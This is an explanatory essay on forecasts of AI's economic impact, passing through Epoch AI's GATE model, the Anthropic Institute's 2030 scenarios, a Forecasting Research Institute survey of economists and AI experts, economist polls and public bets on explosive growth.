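Spending on chips, chip research and software research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The user sets how much effective compute full automation requires, and how far below that point AI begins to affect the economy noticeably. Between the two points, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. That share is about a fifth of all tasks if the gap is five factors of ten, but about half if the gap is two, so automation arrives much more suddenly with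 the smaller gap.

Computing power that is not used for training is used to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers in each task is the computing power assigned to that task divided by the amount needed to match one human worker. Within a task, digital and human labor add together. Across tasks, low output in one limits how much the others can contribute. The combined labor from all tasks is used with capital and land to produce output, part of which pays for more AI.

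After experimenting with GATE, Epoch AI came to think that explosive growth could occur under a wider range of conditions than it had expected. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. But Epoch AI calls GATE's quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than its general patterns.

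One cause is that GATE uses an economist's simplification, replacing companies and markets with an imaginary planner who invests for the good of everyone. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* admits is unrealistic. In one simulation, the ideal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres.

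Some of GATE's other assumptions also overstate AI's economic impact. Digital workers can do physical jobs without robots, and by default people move instantly to whatever tasks remain. The user can instead assume that nobody ever changes tasks, but can't choose anything in between. GATE also understates AI's impact by keeping TFP constant, so AI can't speed up research outside its own field. Nobody knows whether the overstatement or the understatement is larger.

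GATE also assumes that enough computing power will always automate every task. A user who doubts this can postpone full automation, even far into the future, but can't remove it from the model.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek now also works at the Anthropic Institute, where he, Charles Jones and three colleagues published a model of the American economy up to 2030. The model's user sets how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it helps, how often it works alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Korinek and his colleagues chose the three sets of values in the table.

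| Inputs for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses where AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
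| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all human work done with AI: 4%, 12% and 30%. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, which employs 62% of workers, so 30% of all work is almost half of cognitive work. The model leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

The gain in TFP follows almost the same formula as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario,

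0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. GDP rises by 2.7 times as much as TFP, a larger multiplier than Acemoglu's 1.75. When a machine takes over a task, the worker becomes available for other work and firms buy more machines, so output rises even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

### How the institute chose the pace of AI

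Korinek and colleagues based their starting level of capability on data about how people use Claude at work. In late 2025, people used it for tasks worth about 14% of all work, counting assistance at half weight. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues assumed a starting adoption rate of 10% because most of those firms use it for only a few tasks.

The 2030 values are assumptions. The 20% to 50% range for affected work comes from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 exposure ratings, which Acemoglu also used. An AI researcher could reasonably object that even in the extreme scenario, AI takes seven years to do roughly what raters already thought feasible.

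Korinek and colleagues are also cautious about productivity gains. They cite an estimate from Claude conversations that implies people work about five times as fast with AI, lower than the 9 to 12 times mentioned earlier. But they start from gains of 35% to 57%, which are closer to the results of field trials, and in the extreme scenario AI makes people 2.2 times as productive by 2030.

The modest scenario may already be out of date. It has people using AI for 4% of work in 2030, but in the national survey cited earlier, workers said they used generative AI for 6.3% of their hours in May 2026. The measures differ, since not every hour spent with AI gets a task done. Still, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model that anyone can adjust, reports that some economists who read a draft also thought this scenario understated what the data already show.

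### Research and unemployment

In the model, the share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, starting at 3.5% in 2024. AI speeds up research by raising GDP, and therefore the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, because new knowledge accumulates slowly.

For anyone who expects AI to do research itself, the least satisfactory part of the model is that better ideas don't make AI more capable. Any self-improvement has to be part of the capability path that the user enters. The model can't produce explosive growth, although Korinek co-wrote another model that can. He and his colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is likely a lower bound, and more than one outside reader told them it might be too low.

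To produce unemployment, the model divides jobs into two groups, cognitive and all others. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer people for them. Wages in cognitive jobs fall, but each year they close only half the gap to the level at which everyone would keep a job, so firms lay people off. The unemployed then look for work in both groups, but their search is much less effective outside their old group because a programmer, for example, needs time to become an electrician. In normal times, one in seven people who find a job changes group. The substantial and extreme scenarios assume that switching groups is harder than it has been historically.

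In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030 and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in all other jobs are 34% higher, because those workers have become scarce.

### What survives a change of parameters

Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in the return on it, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%. If capital is available without limit at the usual return, GDP rises by 43%. The average wage varies more, from 9% lower than without AI in the first case to 30% higher in the second. So the model reliably predicts that GDP rises and labour's share of it falls, but not whether the average worker earns more.

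They also varied how quickly wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario keep their jobs but earn 42% less. With very rigid wages, their pay is 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of them are unemployed. GDP is between 29% and 37% higher in all these cases. Wage rigidity, which economists disagree about, therefore matters a great deal to cognitive workers such as programmers but barely affects the growth forecast.

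Output and workers' total income can even move in opposite directions. Suppose AI is as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one and creates no new tasks. Suppose also that capital is hard to add. GDP then rises by 7.2%, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

### Changing one side at a time

The published scenarios change capability and economic inputs together, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more. But the paper also gives an exact solution for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs immediately, which makes it easy to combine the capability inputs from one scenario with the economic inputs from another.

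In the table below, capability means how much work AI can affect, how much it helps and how often it replaces the worker. Economics means how widely people use AI and how many new tasks appear. Everything else stays the same. The figures are GDP growth over the year to January 2030 and exclude the small effect through research.

| | Modest economics | Substantial economics | Extreme economics |
|---|---|---|---|
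| Modest capability | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Substantial capability | 3.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Extreme capability | 4.7% | 10.7% | 19.3% |

With economics at the middle setting, changing capability from modest to extreme raises growth by 7.3 percentage points, from 3.4% to 10.7%. With capability at the middle setting, changing economics raises growth by 5.9 points, from 3.1% to 9.0%. Capability matters slightly more, but the difference depends on the ranges that Korinek and colleagues chose.

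In the corners of the table, extreme capability with modest adoption gives 4.7% growth, and so does modest capability with extreme adoption. Both have to be high for growth to reach double digits, because the model multiplies capability by adoption. An AI researcher who is right about capability, or an economist who is right about adoption, can therefore still be wrong about growth by a factor of four.

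Workers' difficulty in changing jobs accounts for most of the difference between the 19.3% in the table and the published 15.4%, but it has little effect in the milder scenarios.

Weak links also limit the growth gained from further increases in capability. In the extreme scenario with full employment, AI makes people 2.2 times as productive on affected tasks, and GDP in 2030 is 43% higher than without AI. If AI made people five times as productive on those tasks, as the Claude estimate implies, GDP would be 58% higher. Letting AI affect more kinds of work would raise GDP more, but the model limits AI to the 62% of work that is cognitive.

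Splitting the inputs between two fields is also somewhat artificial. Firms would probably adopt a system sooner if it needed less supervision, so a higher capability setting should usually come with a higher adoption setting. Users have to make that connection themselves, because the model doesn't link the two settings.

### Who chooses the path

All three models rely on outside assumptions about the hardest question, which is how capable AI will become. This is true even when a model offers fewer choices. RAND, a research organisation, compares a world of AI agents with one that limits AI to tools, and finds that agents raise growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year up to 2045. This result assumes that capable agents arrive and that the problems of making them safe get solved.

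Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and converted their answers into model inputs. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI. But the answers on capability depended heavily on the question. The median cognitive worker's answers about eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, implied that AI would be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median of 27%. If that figure applied to all cognitive work, capability would be slightly below the modest scenario.

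The three scenarios start from the same levels of capability and adoption, and almost all of the difference between their results appears after 2027. Growth figures for 2026 are therefore little help in telling which path the economy is on, and better data will take a while to arrive.

People can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, stressed in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined". A month later, at the IMF and World Bank meetings, Jack Clark, who leads the institute according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), mentioned $44 trillion, which is the extreme scenario's GDP. He said "could", but a listener would need the paper to know that the figure assumes AI does almost half of cognitive work, and that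 some outside economists considered the scenario a thought experiment.

### Economists inside AI companies

Several economists who study AI and growth now work for companies that build AI, including Imas at Google DeepMind and Jones, who disclosed his mid-2026 move to Anthropic. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed the Anthropic Institute alongside his University of Virginia post and said the views were his own.

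Anthropic's economists gain knowledge that university economists mostly lack. The company can see which tasks people give to Claude and whether they delegate the work or collaborate on it, and the new model uses both kinds of information. The economists can also ask the people who train Claude why a system fails at something and whether the next one will too. The answers help them make judgments that earlier economists had to borrow or guess.

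The conflict of interest is just as real. Anthropic raises money partly on expectations of how much AI will be worth, and it says the model will inform its policy proposals. Its economists now depend on the company for their pay, and they may also come to share their colleagues' expectations.

The paper doesn't read like an advertisement. It finds only a small effect through research, and its extreme scenario has more unemployment than the United States saw after the financial crisis. Korinek published his 18% scenario, and Jones his work on weak links, before joining the company, so they already held those views, which may have helped them get hired. Acemoglu, Moll and Benjamin Jones were among the economists who commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and it published some of their unresolved criticisms.

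Bias could still enter through the choice of scenarios or through what the model omits, including catastrophic risks. The public equations offer some protection, since a sceptical economist can change any input and see what happens to growth. The Claude data behind the starting point are harder to check, because outsiders can't collect them themselves.

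## What surveys find when both groups answer the same questions

A model's scenarios reflect the judgment of the few people who wrote them. To find out what economists and AI experts believe more generally, Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI progress to both groups and asked how likely each level was and how fast the American economy would grow in each. Because everyone answered the same questions, readers can check whether the groups disagree about AI progress or about its economic effects.

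### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Twenty-seven of the AI experts worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Most of them had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

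The survey took about eight hours. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. Participants could win prizes for the best explanations but not for accuracy, which nobody could yet judge for 2050.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. They later excluded some who didn't meet their criteria. The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous economists, which included Nobel laureates. Giving more weight to the under-represented kinds of economist made little difference to the results. The groups of AI experts were too small for the same correction, so their answers may not represent the field.

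### What they expected

The scenarios covered AI's abilities at the end of 2030, including the examples in the table.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than every freelancer |
| Research | Reviews the literature like a good PhD student | Automated labs quickly improve solar cells | Years of work take months or days |
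| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of such systems.

In the next table, growth "to 2030" means the yearly average for 2025 to 2029, and growth "by 2050" means the yearly average for 2045 to 2049. All growth figures are medians.

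| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth by 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth by 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts hardly differed in how much progress they expected from AI. They differed most about growth by 2050 after rapid progress, which AI experts forecast at 5.3% and economists at 3.5%. Even the higher forecast is only about half the 10% needed for double-digit growth. In the rapid-progress scenario, the typical AI expert saw a one in ten chance of growth above 9.3%, and the typical economist saw a one in ten chance of growth above 7%.

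The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth is less cautious than it looks, because most other forecasts are lower. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Two forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%, about a percentage point below what the surveyed economists expected by then.

Still, they expected surprisingly little from rapid progress. They forecast growth of 3.3% a year with rapid progress and 2.0% with slow progress, a difference that would leave GDP about 6.5% higher after five years. In the Anthropic Institute's middle scenario, where AI can affect only 30% of work, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than without AI.

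The economists' written explanations mostly concern what happens after an AI system exists. According to Karger and colleagues, economists mentioned the long delays with electricity and personal computers, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. Several pointed out that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often wrote about scientific breakthroughs.

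The economists' adoption forecasts fit these explanations. Assuming rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. So 20 years after AI could do most tasks as cheaply as people, workers would still spend more than a third of their hours working without it. This measure may exclude work that AI does entirely on its own.

Economists predicted that rapid AI progress would reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and raise the richest tenth of households' share of wealth from 71% to 80%. They also expected labour productivity to be growing by 4% a year, faster than GDP, presumably because fewer people would be working. Most economists (72%) supported retraining, but only 14% supported guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 57% of the public.

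### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The survey is relevant to Cunningham's claim about the published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve, and much less in how quickly they expect firms to adopt it or how easily they think it can replace human work.

His list partly supports him. Korinek's two estimates, for example, show that the same economist can reach very different numbers by making different assumptions about AI. But a list of published forecasts doesn't show what the forecasters would predict if they all made the same assumptions about AI.

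Karger and colleagues could check this because they asked for growth forecasts under fixed scenarios. In an invented example of their method, Ruth expects growth of 2.2% and Omar expects 3.0%. The table gives two possible reasons for the difference.

| | They disagree about AI | They disagree about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's chance of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Omar's chance of rapid progress | 50% | 30% |
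| Ruth's growth forecast without / with rapid progress | 2% / 4% | 1.6% / 3.6% |
| Omar's growth forecast without / with rapid progress | 2% / 4% | 2.4% / 4.4% |
| Ruth's overall forecast | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Omar's overall forecast | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Anyone who saw only the overall forecasts couldn't tell the two cases apart. The forecasts for each scenario reveal which one it is.

The method then compares this disagreement with the other variation in the forecasts, using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Ruth and Omar are each 0.4 points from their average of 2.6%, so their disagreement contributes 0.4² = 0.16. The rest comes from their own uncertainty. Not knowing which scenario will happen adds about 0.7 or 0.8. They also can't predict growth exactly within a scenario, and if their typical error there is 1.5 points, that adds 1.5² = 2.25. In both cases, disagreement is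 only about 5% of the total variance.

For the economists' GDP forecasts, the shares are:

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about capability | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about effects at a given capability | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about capability | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given capability | 78.7% | 75.3% |

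Disagreement about effects is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in the economists' forecasts of employment, income and wealth, and concluded that the opposite of Cunningham's claim is true. Results from a related panel in February 2026 are also consistent with this conclusion, since its respondents thought rapid progress was more likely than those in the main survey did, yet made similar economic forecasts.

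### Why the capability share is so small

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The share is still only 0.3% because they think rapid progress would add little to growth, so their disagreement barely affects the growth forecasts.

In the example, disagreement about capability contributes

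Var(p) × g²

where Var(p) is the variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress and g is the growth they expect it to add. For Ruth and Omar, that is 0.04 × 2² = 0.16. If they both thought rapid progress would add 0.2 points instead of 2, the result would be a hundred times smaller, although they would disagree about AI just as much.

The economists' shares imply that g is about 1 percentage point. With g this small, even extreme disagreement about AI capability would barely show up in the shares. If 14% of the economists had been certain that rapid progress was coming and the rest certain that it wasn't, their uncertainty about capability would have become disagreement, but capability's total share would still have been only about 5%, a third of the share for effects.

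The economists' actual disagreement about AI capability would matter as much as their disagreement about its effects only if they expected rapid progress to add about 7 points to growth. Many AI researchers who make growth forecasts expect at least that much, so among people like them, disagreement about capability could easily matter more. Whether Cunningham is right about a group therefore depends on what its members believe about economics.

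The survey's dates also make capability look less important. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the 2030 growth figure is an average for 2025 to 2029. Even someone who expected such AI to transform the economy immediately would have little reason to raise that average much, because most of those years come before the AI exists.

The 2050 forecasts allow plenty of time for AI to affect growth, but two economists who agree about AI in 2030 can still disagree about how much it will improve over the following 20 years. The calculation treats any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects on growth.

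Peter McCluskey, for example, took the survey as a superforecaster and criticised it in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He no longer had his survey answers, so he quoted the ones he gave to equivalent questions in the related panel. He put the chance of rapid progress at 49%, higher than any other superforecaster in the main survey, and expected growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% growth.

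McCluskey expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, so his forecast for 2050 differed little between the two scenarios. Under this method, his dispute with the other forecasters would count as mostly about AI's effects, but a large part of it is about what AI will be able to do in 2035.

He also doubts that capability and adoption can be separated over more than a few years. He argues that if AI could run most of a new company, such companies could replace old ones that were slow to adopt it. If he is right, an economist's forecast of adoption in the rapid scenario includes a judgment about what AI can do, even though Karger and colleagues specified AI's capabilities in advance.

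Another weakness is that the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, although economists disagreed about how likely slow progress was. A quarter gave it less than 17% and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Those who expected slow progress would tend to forecast lower growth, and the calculation counts this difference as disagreement about effects. But economists expected only about 0.6 percentage points more growth under moderate progress than under slow progress. A rough estimate suggests that separating the two scenarios would move only one or two percentage points of variance from effects to capability.

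The rapid scenario also combines advances in software and robotics. One economist might imagine excellent software and clumsy robots while another takes the description literally, so their forecasts would differ because they have different AI in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the description mostly imagined better software and worse robots. That shared tendency makes comparisons between economists more reliable, but it also means that some forecasts for the rapid scenario assume less progress than it describes.

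Finally, Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% when pooling them, so that a few very high numbers wouldn't dominate the variance. This makes sense for typical economists, who rarely forecast growth that high. But the public dispute is largely about whether growth will exceed 10%, so the cap removes much of the disagreement that needs explaining.

### Comparing the two groups

Cunningham's thesis is mainly about why economists and AI insiders disagree with each other, but the variance shares above cover only economists. Comparing the two groups' medians tests it more directly. If disagreement about AI explained the gap, the groups should have given different odds for the scenarios and similar growth forecasts within each one. Instead, they gave nearly the same odds for moderate or rapid progress but different growth forecasts for the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

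On this evidence, Cunningham's thesis is wrong about the survey respondents. Economists who imagine very capable AI still expect modest growth, as Moll and Imas do. The thesis may still be right about the published forecasts. The 1.8-point gap between the groups is much smaller than the gap between the forecasts of Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner, who assume very different AI.

A reader could also rely on each group only for its own subject, combining the AI experts' odds with the economists' growth forecasts. Since the two groups gave similar odds, the overall forecast would stay close to 2.5%. This approach is weakest for the rapid scenario, because no economist has data from an economy with AI like that. The economists seem to know this, since they gave much wider ranges for growth in that scenario. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which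 the survey displayed prominently.

### A tournament that failed to bring the groups together

If the groups disagree because each lacks the other's knowledge, sharing that knowledge should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Asterisk describes. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. A 15% rate is about half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

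Participants explained their forecasts and read one another's arguments. The institute rewarded them for clear explanations and for correctly predicting the other group's forecasts, which required them to understand its reasoning. At the start, the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance and the median AI expert gave 25%. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' median was still 25%.

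In 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time. Over two months, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent 20 to 80 hours studying each other's arguments, and each side had to summarise the other's position to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The study was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so it is only indirect evidence about growth. But it makes it less likely that forecasts in the tournament failed to converge because participants hadn't listened to each other.

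The sceptic writing in Asterisk attributes the disagreement to weak arguments and different starting beliefs. He argues that people should change their minds only as much as the evidence justifies. Suppose both groups saw evidence that is three times as likely if 15% growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who had given such growth a 25% chance should move to 50%, while someone who had given it 2.5% should move only to about 7%. To move the second person to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely. He thinks economic models provide no evidence that strong.

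This explains why the groups stayed apart, but not why they moved further apart. If the AI experts had given the arguments the same weight as the superforecasters did, their estimate would have dropped from 25% to about 14%, but it didn't change. So the groups must have judged the arguments differently as well, unless the superforecasters were mostly reacting to one another.

A median forecast doesn't show how seriously people take the possibility of much faster growth. In the later survey, AI experts and superforecasters gave the same median forecast for growth to 2030 and differed by only half a percentage point for 2050. In the tournament, however, AI experts thought growth above 15% was ten times as likely as superforecasters did.

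### Whether the loudest voices are typical

The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls well-known economists. It asked its American panel whether adopting AI would "lead to a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The Clark Center weighted the answers by how confident the economists were and found that 46% agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed.

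In the comments, Acemoglu saw "huge uncertainty", and Pete Klenow of Stanford replied, "The stock market seems to think so." Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought the statistics would probably understate them at first.

The question doesn't define "substantial," so one economist who agreed may have expected an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, and another 3 points. The poll therefore doesn't measure what growth rate economists expect, but it suggests that few of these economists rule out a noticeable effect.

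An earlier poll, the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, covered a longer period. It asked economists whether ten years of AI use would raise growth over the following two decades, and whether the effect would be much bigger than the internet's. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley thought a delay until 2033 to 2053 was about right, given how long economies took to adapt to earlier technologies. Richard Thaler of the University of Chicago was more doubtful, and asked why AI should succeed if the internet and smartphones hadn't "moved the needle".

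These polls suggest that Acemoglu's number is lower than most economists would choose. The surveyed economists' forecasts also suggest this. They expected TFP to grow by 1.2% a year to 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, compared with 1% recently. Not all of that increase has to come from AI, but even the smaller increase, 0.2 percentage points, is about three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add each year. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined other economists and AI researchers in calling for preparation for AI's economic transformation. The call shows that they are concerned, but it doesn't commit them to a growth rate.

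The surveyed AI experts expected far less growth than Amodei or Aschenbrenner did. Most AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought the world economy would not grow by 15% in any year this century. In a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Karger and colleagues cite, the median respondent expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2047. That date makes near-term explosive growth look unlikely, though the researchers answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

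McCluskey doubts that the surveyed AI experts were typical of people at the leading companies. He had expected their forecasts for 2050 to be five or ten times higher. By his count, the list of industry staff had 2,209 names, including some duplicates, and only 30 finished the survey. He suspects that the people who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time off from building it. The payment of at most $1,000 may have had a similar effect, since it is worth more to a young academic than to an engineer at a leading AI company. But some of the keenest believers may also have been eager to take part, and nobody has data on the people who didn't reply, so the size of this bias is unknown.

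Published forecasts have the opposite problem. People who expect AI to make little difference to growth, or who have no firm view, are less likely to write essays about it, and reporters are less likely to quote them. The typical view inside AI companies is probably between the survey's medians and the numbers in the essays, a range from about 3% to well over 10%.

A person's group is a poor guide to what they expect. Karger and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them. McCluskey belongs to the group with some of the lowest forecasts. One of the surveyed economists entered 20% growth as the best case for 2050, calling it "material utopia for all", and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless by then.

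## Bets, markets and past forecasts

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong about growth in 2050, but several people in this dispute have bet their own money, which made them write down exactly what would prove them wrong. Some older forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Bond prices and corporate investment may also show what people expect without a survey.

### Bets on growth

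In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, and Tom Cohen. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics include AI systems in the population, the bettors will leave those systems out of the count.

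MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000, of which $200,000 is Ho's. The fast-growth side gains $4 for every $1 it risks, so it breaks even if the probability p of winning satisfies

4p = 1 − p, or p = 20%

The odds suggest only that one side thinks the probability is above 20% and the other thinks it is below. In another wager, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the break-even probability of a crash is 16.67%, but one bettor puts the chance at about 25% and the other at about 4%.

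"Higher than 20%" may understate how likely a bettor on fast growth must think it is. The terms adjust the payments for inflation, but an extra dollar still matters less to someone who has become much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to that bettor in a boom, they would break even at a probability of 33%. This is less of a concern for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

Bets on the end of the world have a more extreme version of this problem. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist, economist Bryan Caplan, paid first. He gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. The growth bettors could have arranged something similar, but they pay only at the end and hold no money in escrow.

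The 15% threshold also leaves much of the dispute unsettled. If the economy grew by 12% a year until 2033, Amodei's forecast would be right and Moll's would be wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in its fastest year. Adjusted for population growth, that would be so close to 15% per person that the bettors' rule for close calls would probably apply.

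Three older bets are about the whole world. Caplan takes the sceptical side in two of them, which he describes in *Explosive Growth Bet* and *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

| Bettors (fast side first) | The fast side wins if | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett, Ted Sanders | World output or energy use exceeds 130% of its earlier yearly peak | January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% |
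| Barnett, Caplan | World output exceeds 130% of its earlier yearly peak | January 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky, Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

Barnett, an AI researcher then at Epoch AI, set his stakes in units of American shares bought in 2023 because, as Caplan explains, $2,000 in cash would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. Caplan expects bottlenecks to prevent such growth, especially political ones such as building permits. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, but Barnett needs a rise of only 30% to win the bet.

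Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, set a lower bar for growth. He wins if world output quadruples in 20 years, which takes average growth of 7.2% a year. If growth stayed at about 3% until 2034, it would then have to average about 11.5% a year. He also wins if output halves, so he could win because of a catastrophe rather than a boom. Caplan judges the result himself and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as AI systems building things in space.

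None of these growth bets has been won yet, but this is only weak evidence about which side is right. Those betting on fast growth can win at any time before the deadline, while the sceptics can't win until it passes.

### Economists' predictions about AI

Predictions about what AI can do can be checked sooner. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, Caplan bet Barnett $500 at even odds that AI would not soon earn top marks. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams, taking each exam once. Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

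Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, according to Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. The cutoff for an A was 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029.

Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his answers in its training data, so he gave it an exam from a new course. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. He didn't concede the bet in 2023, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, but he had clearly been wrong about the pace of AI. Until then, he had won all his bets for nearly two decades, according to the forecasting site Metaculus.

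His base rate was probably a poor guide because it covered whole technologies, many of which fail for commercial reasons. Predicting whether a language model can answer exam questions is a much narrower task, and the progress from one model to the next was better evidence. A reader of his blog pointed out that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world.

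Acemoglu did better in 2024, when he rightly expected fast progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, but he was too cautious about scientific advances, at least in mathematics. The economists who forecast the result of METR's trial made the opposite mistake and expected far too much of AI.

Correct observations can also go out of date. An author on Econlib, an economics website, tried to stump OpenAI's o1 model with a question about supply and demand. In its answer, the quantity people wanted to buy had fallen and the quantity on sale had risen, yet the market was still in balance. The failure was real, but it was evidence only about o1. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling gives a sceptic about a 60% chance of winning a bet that the economy will still look normal in February 2029, but expects many or all of the sceptic's benchmarks to fall within six or eight years.

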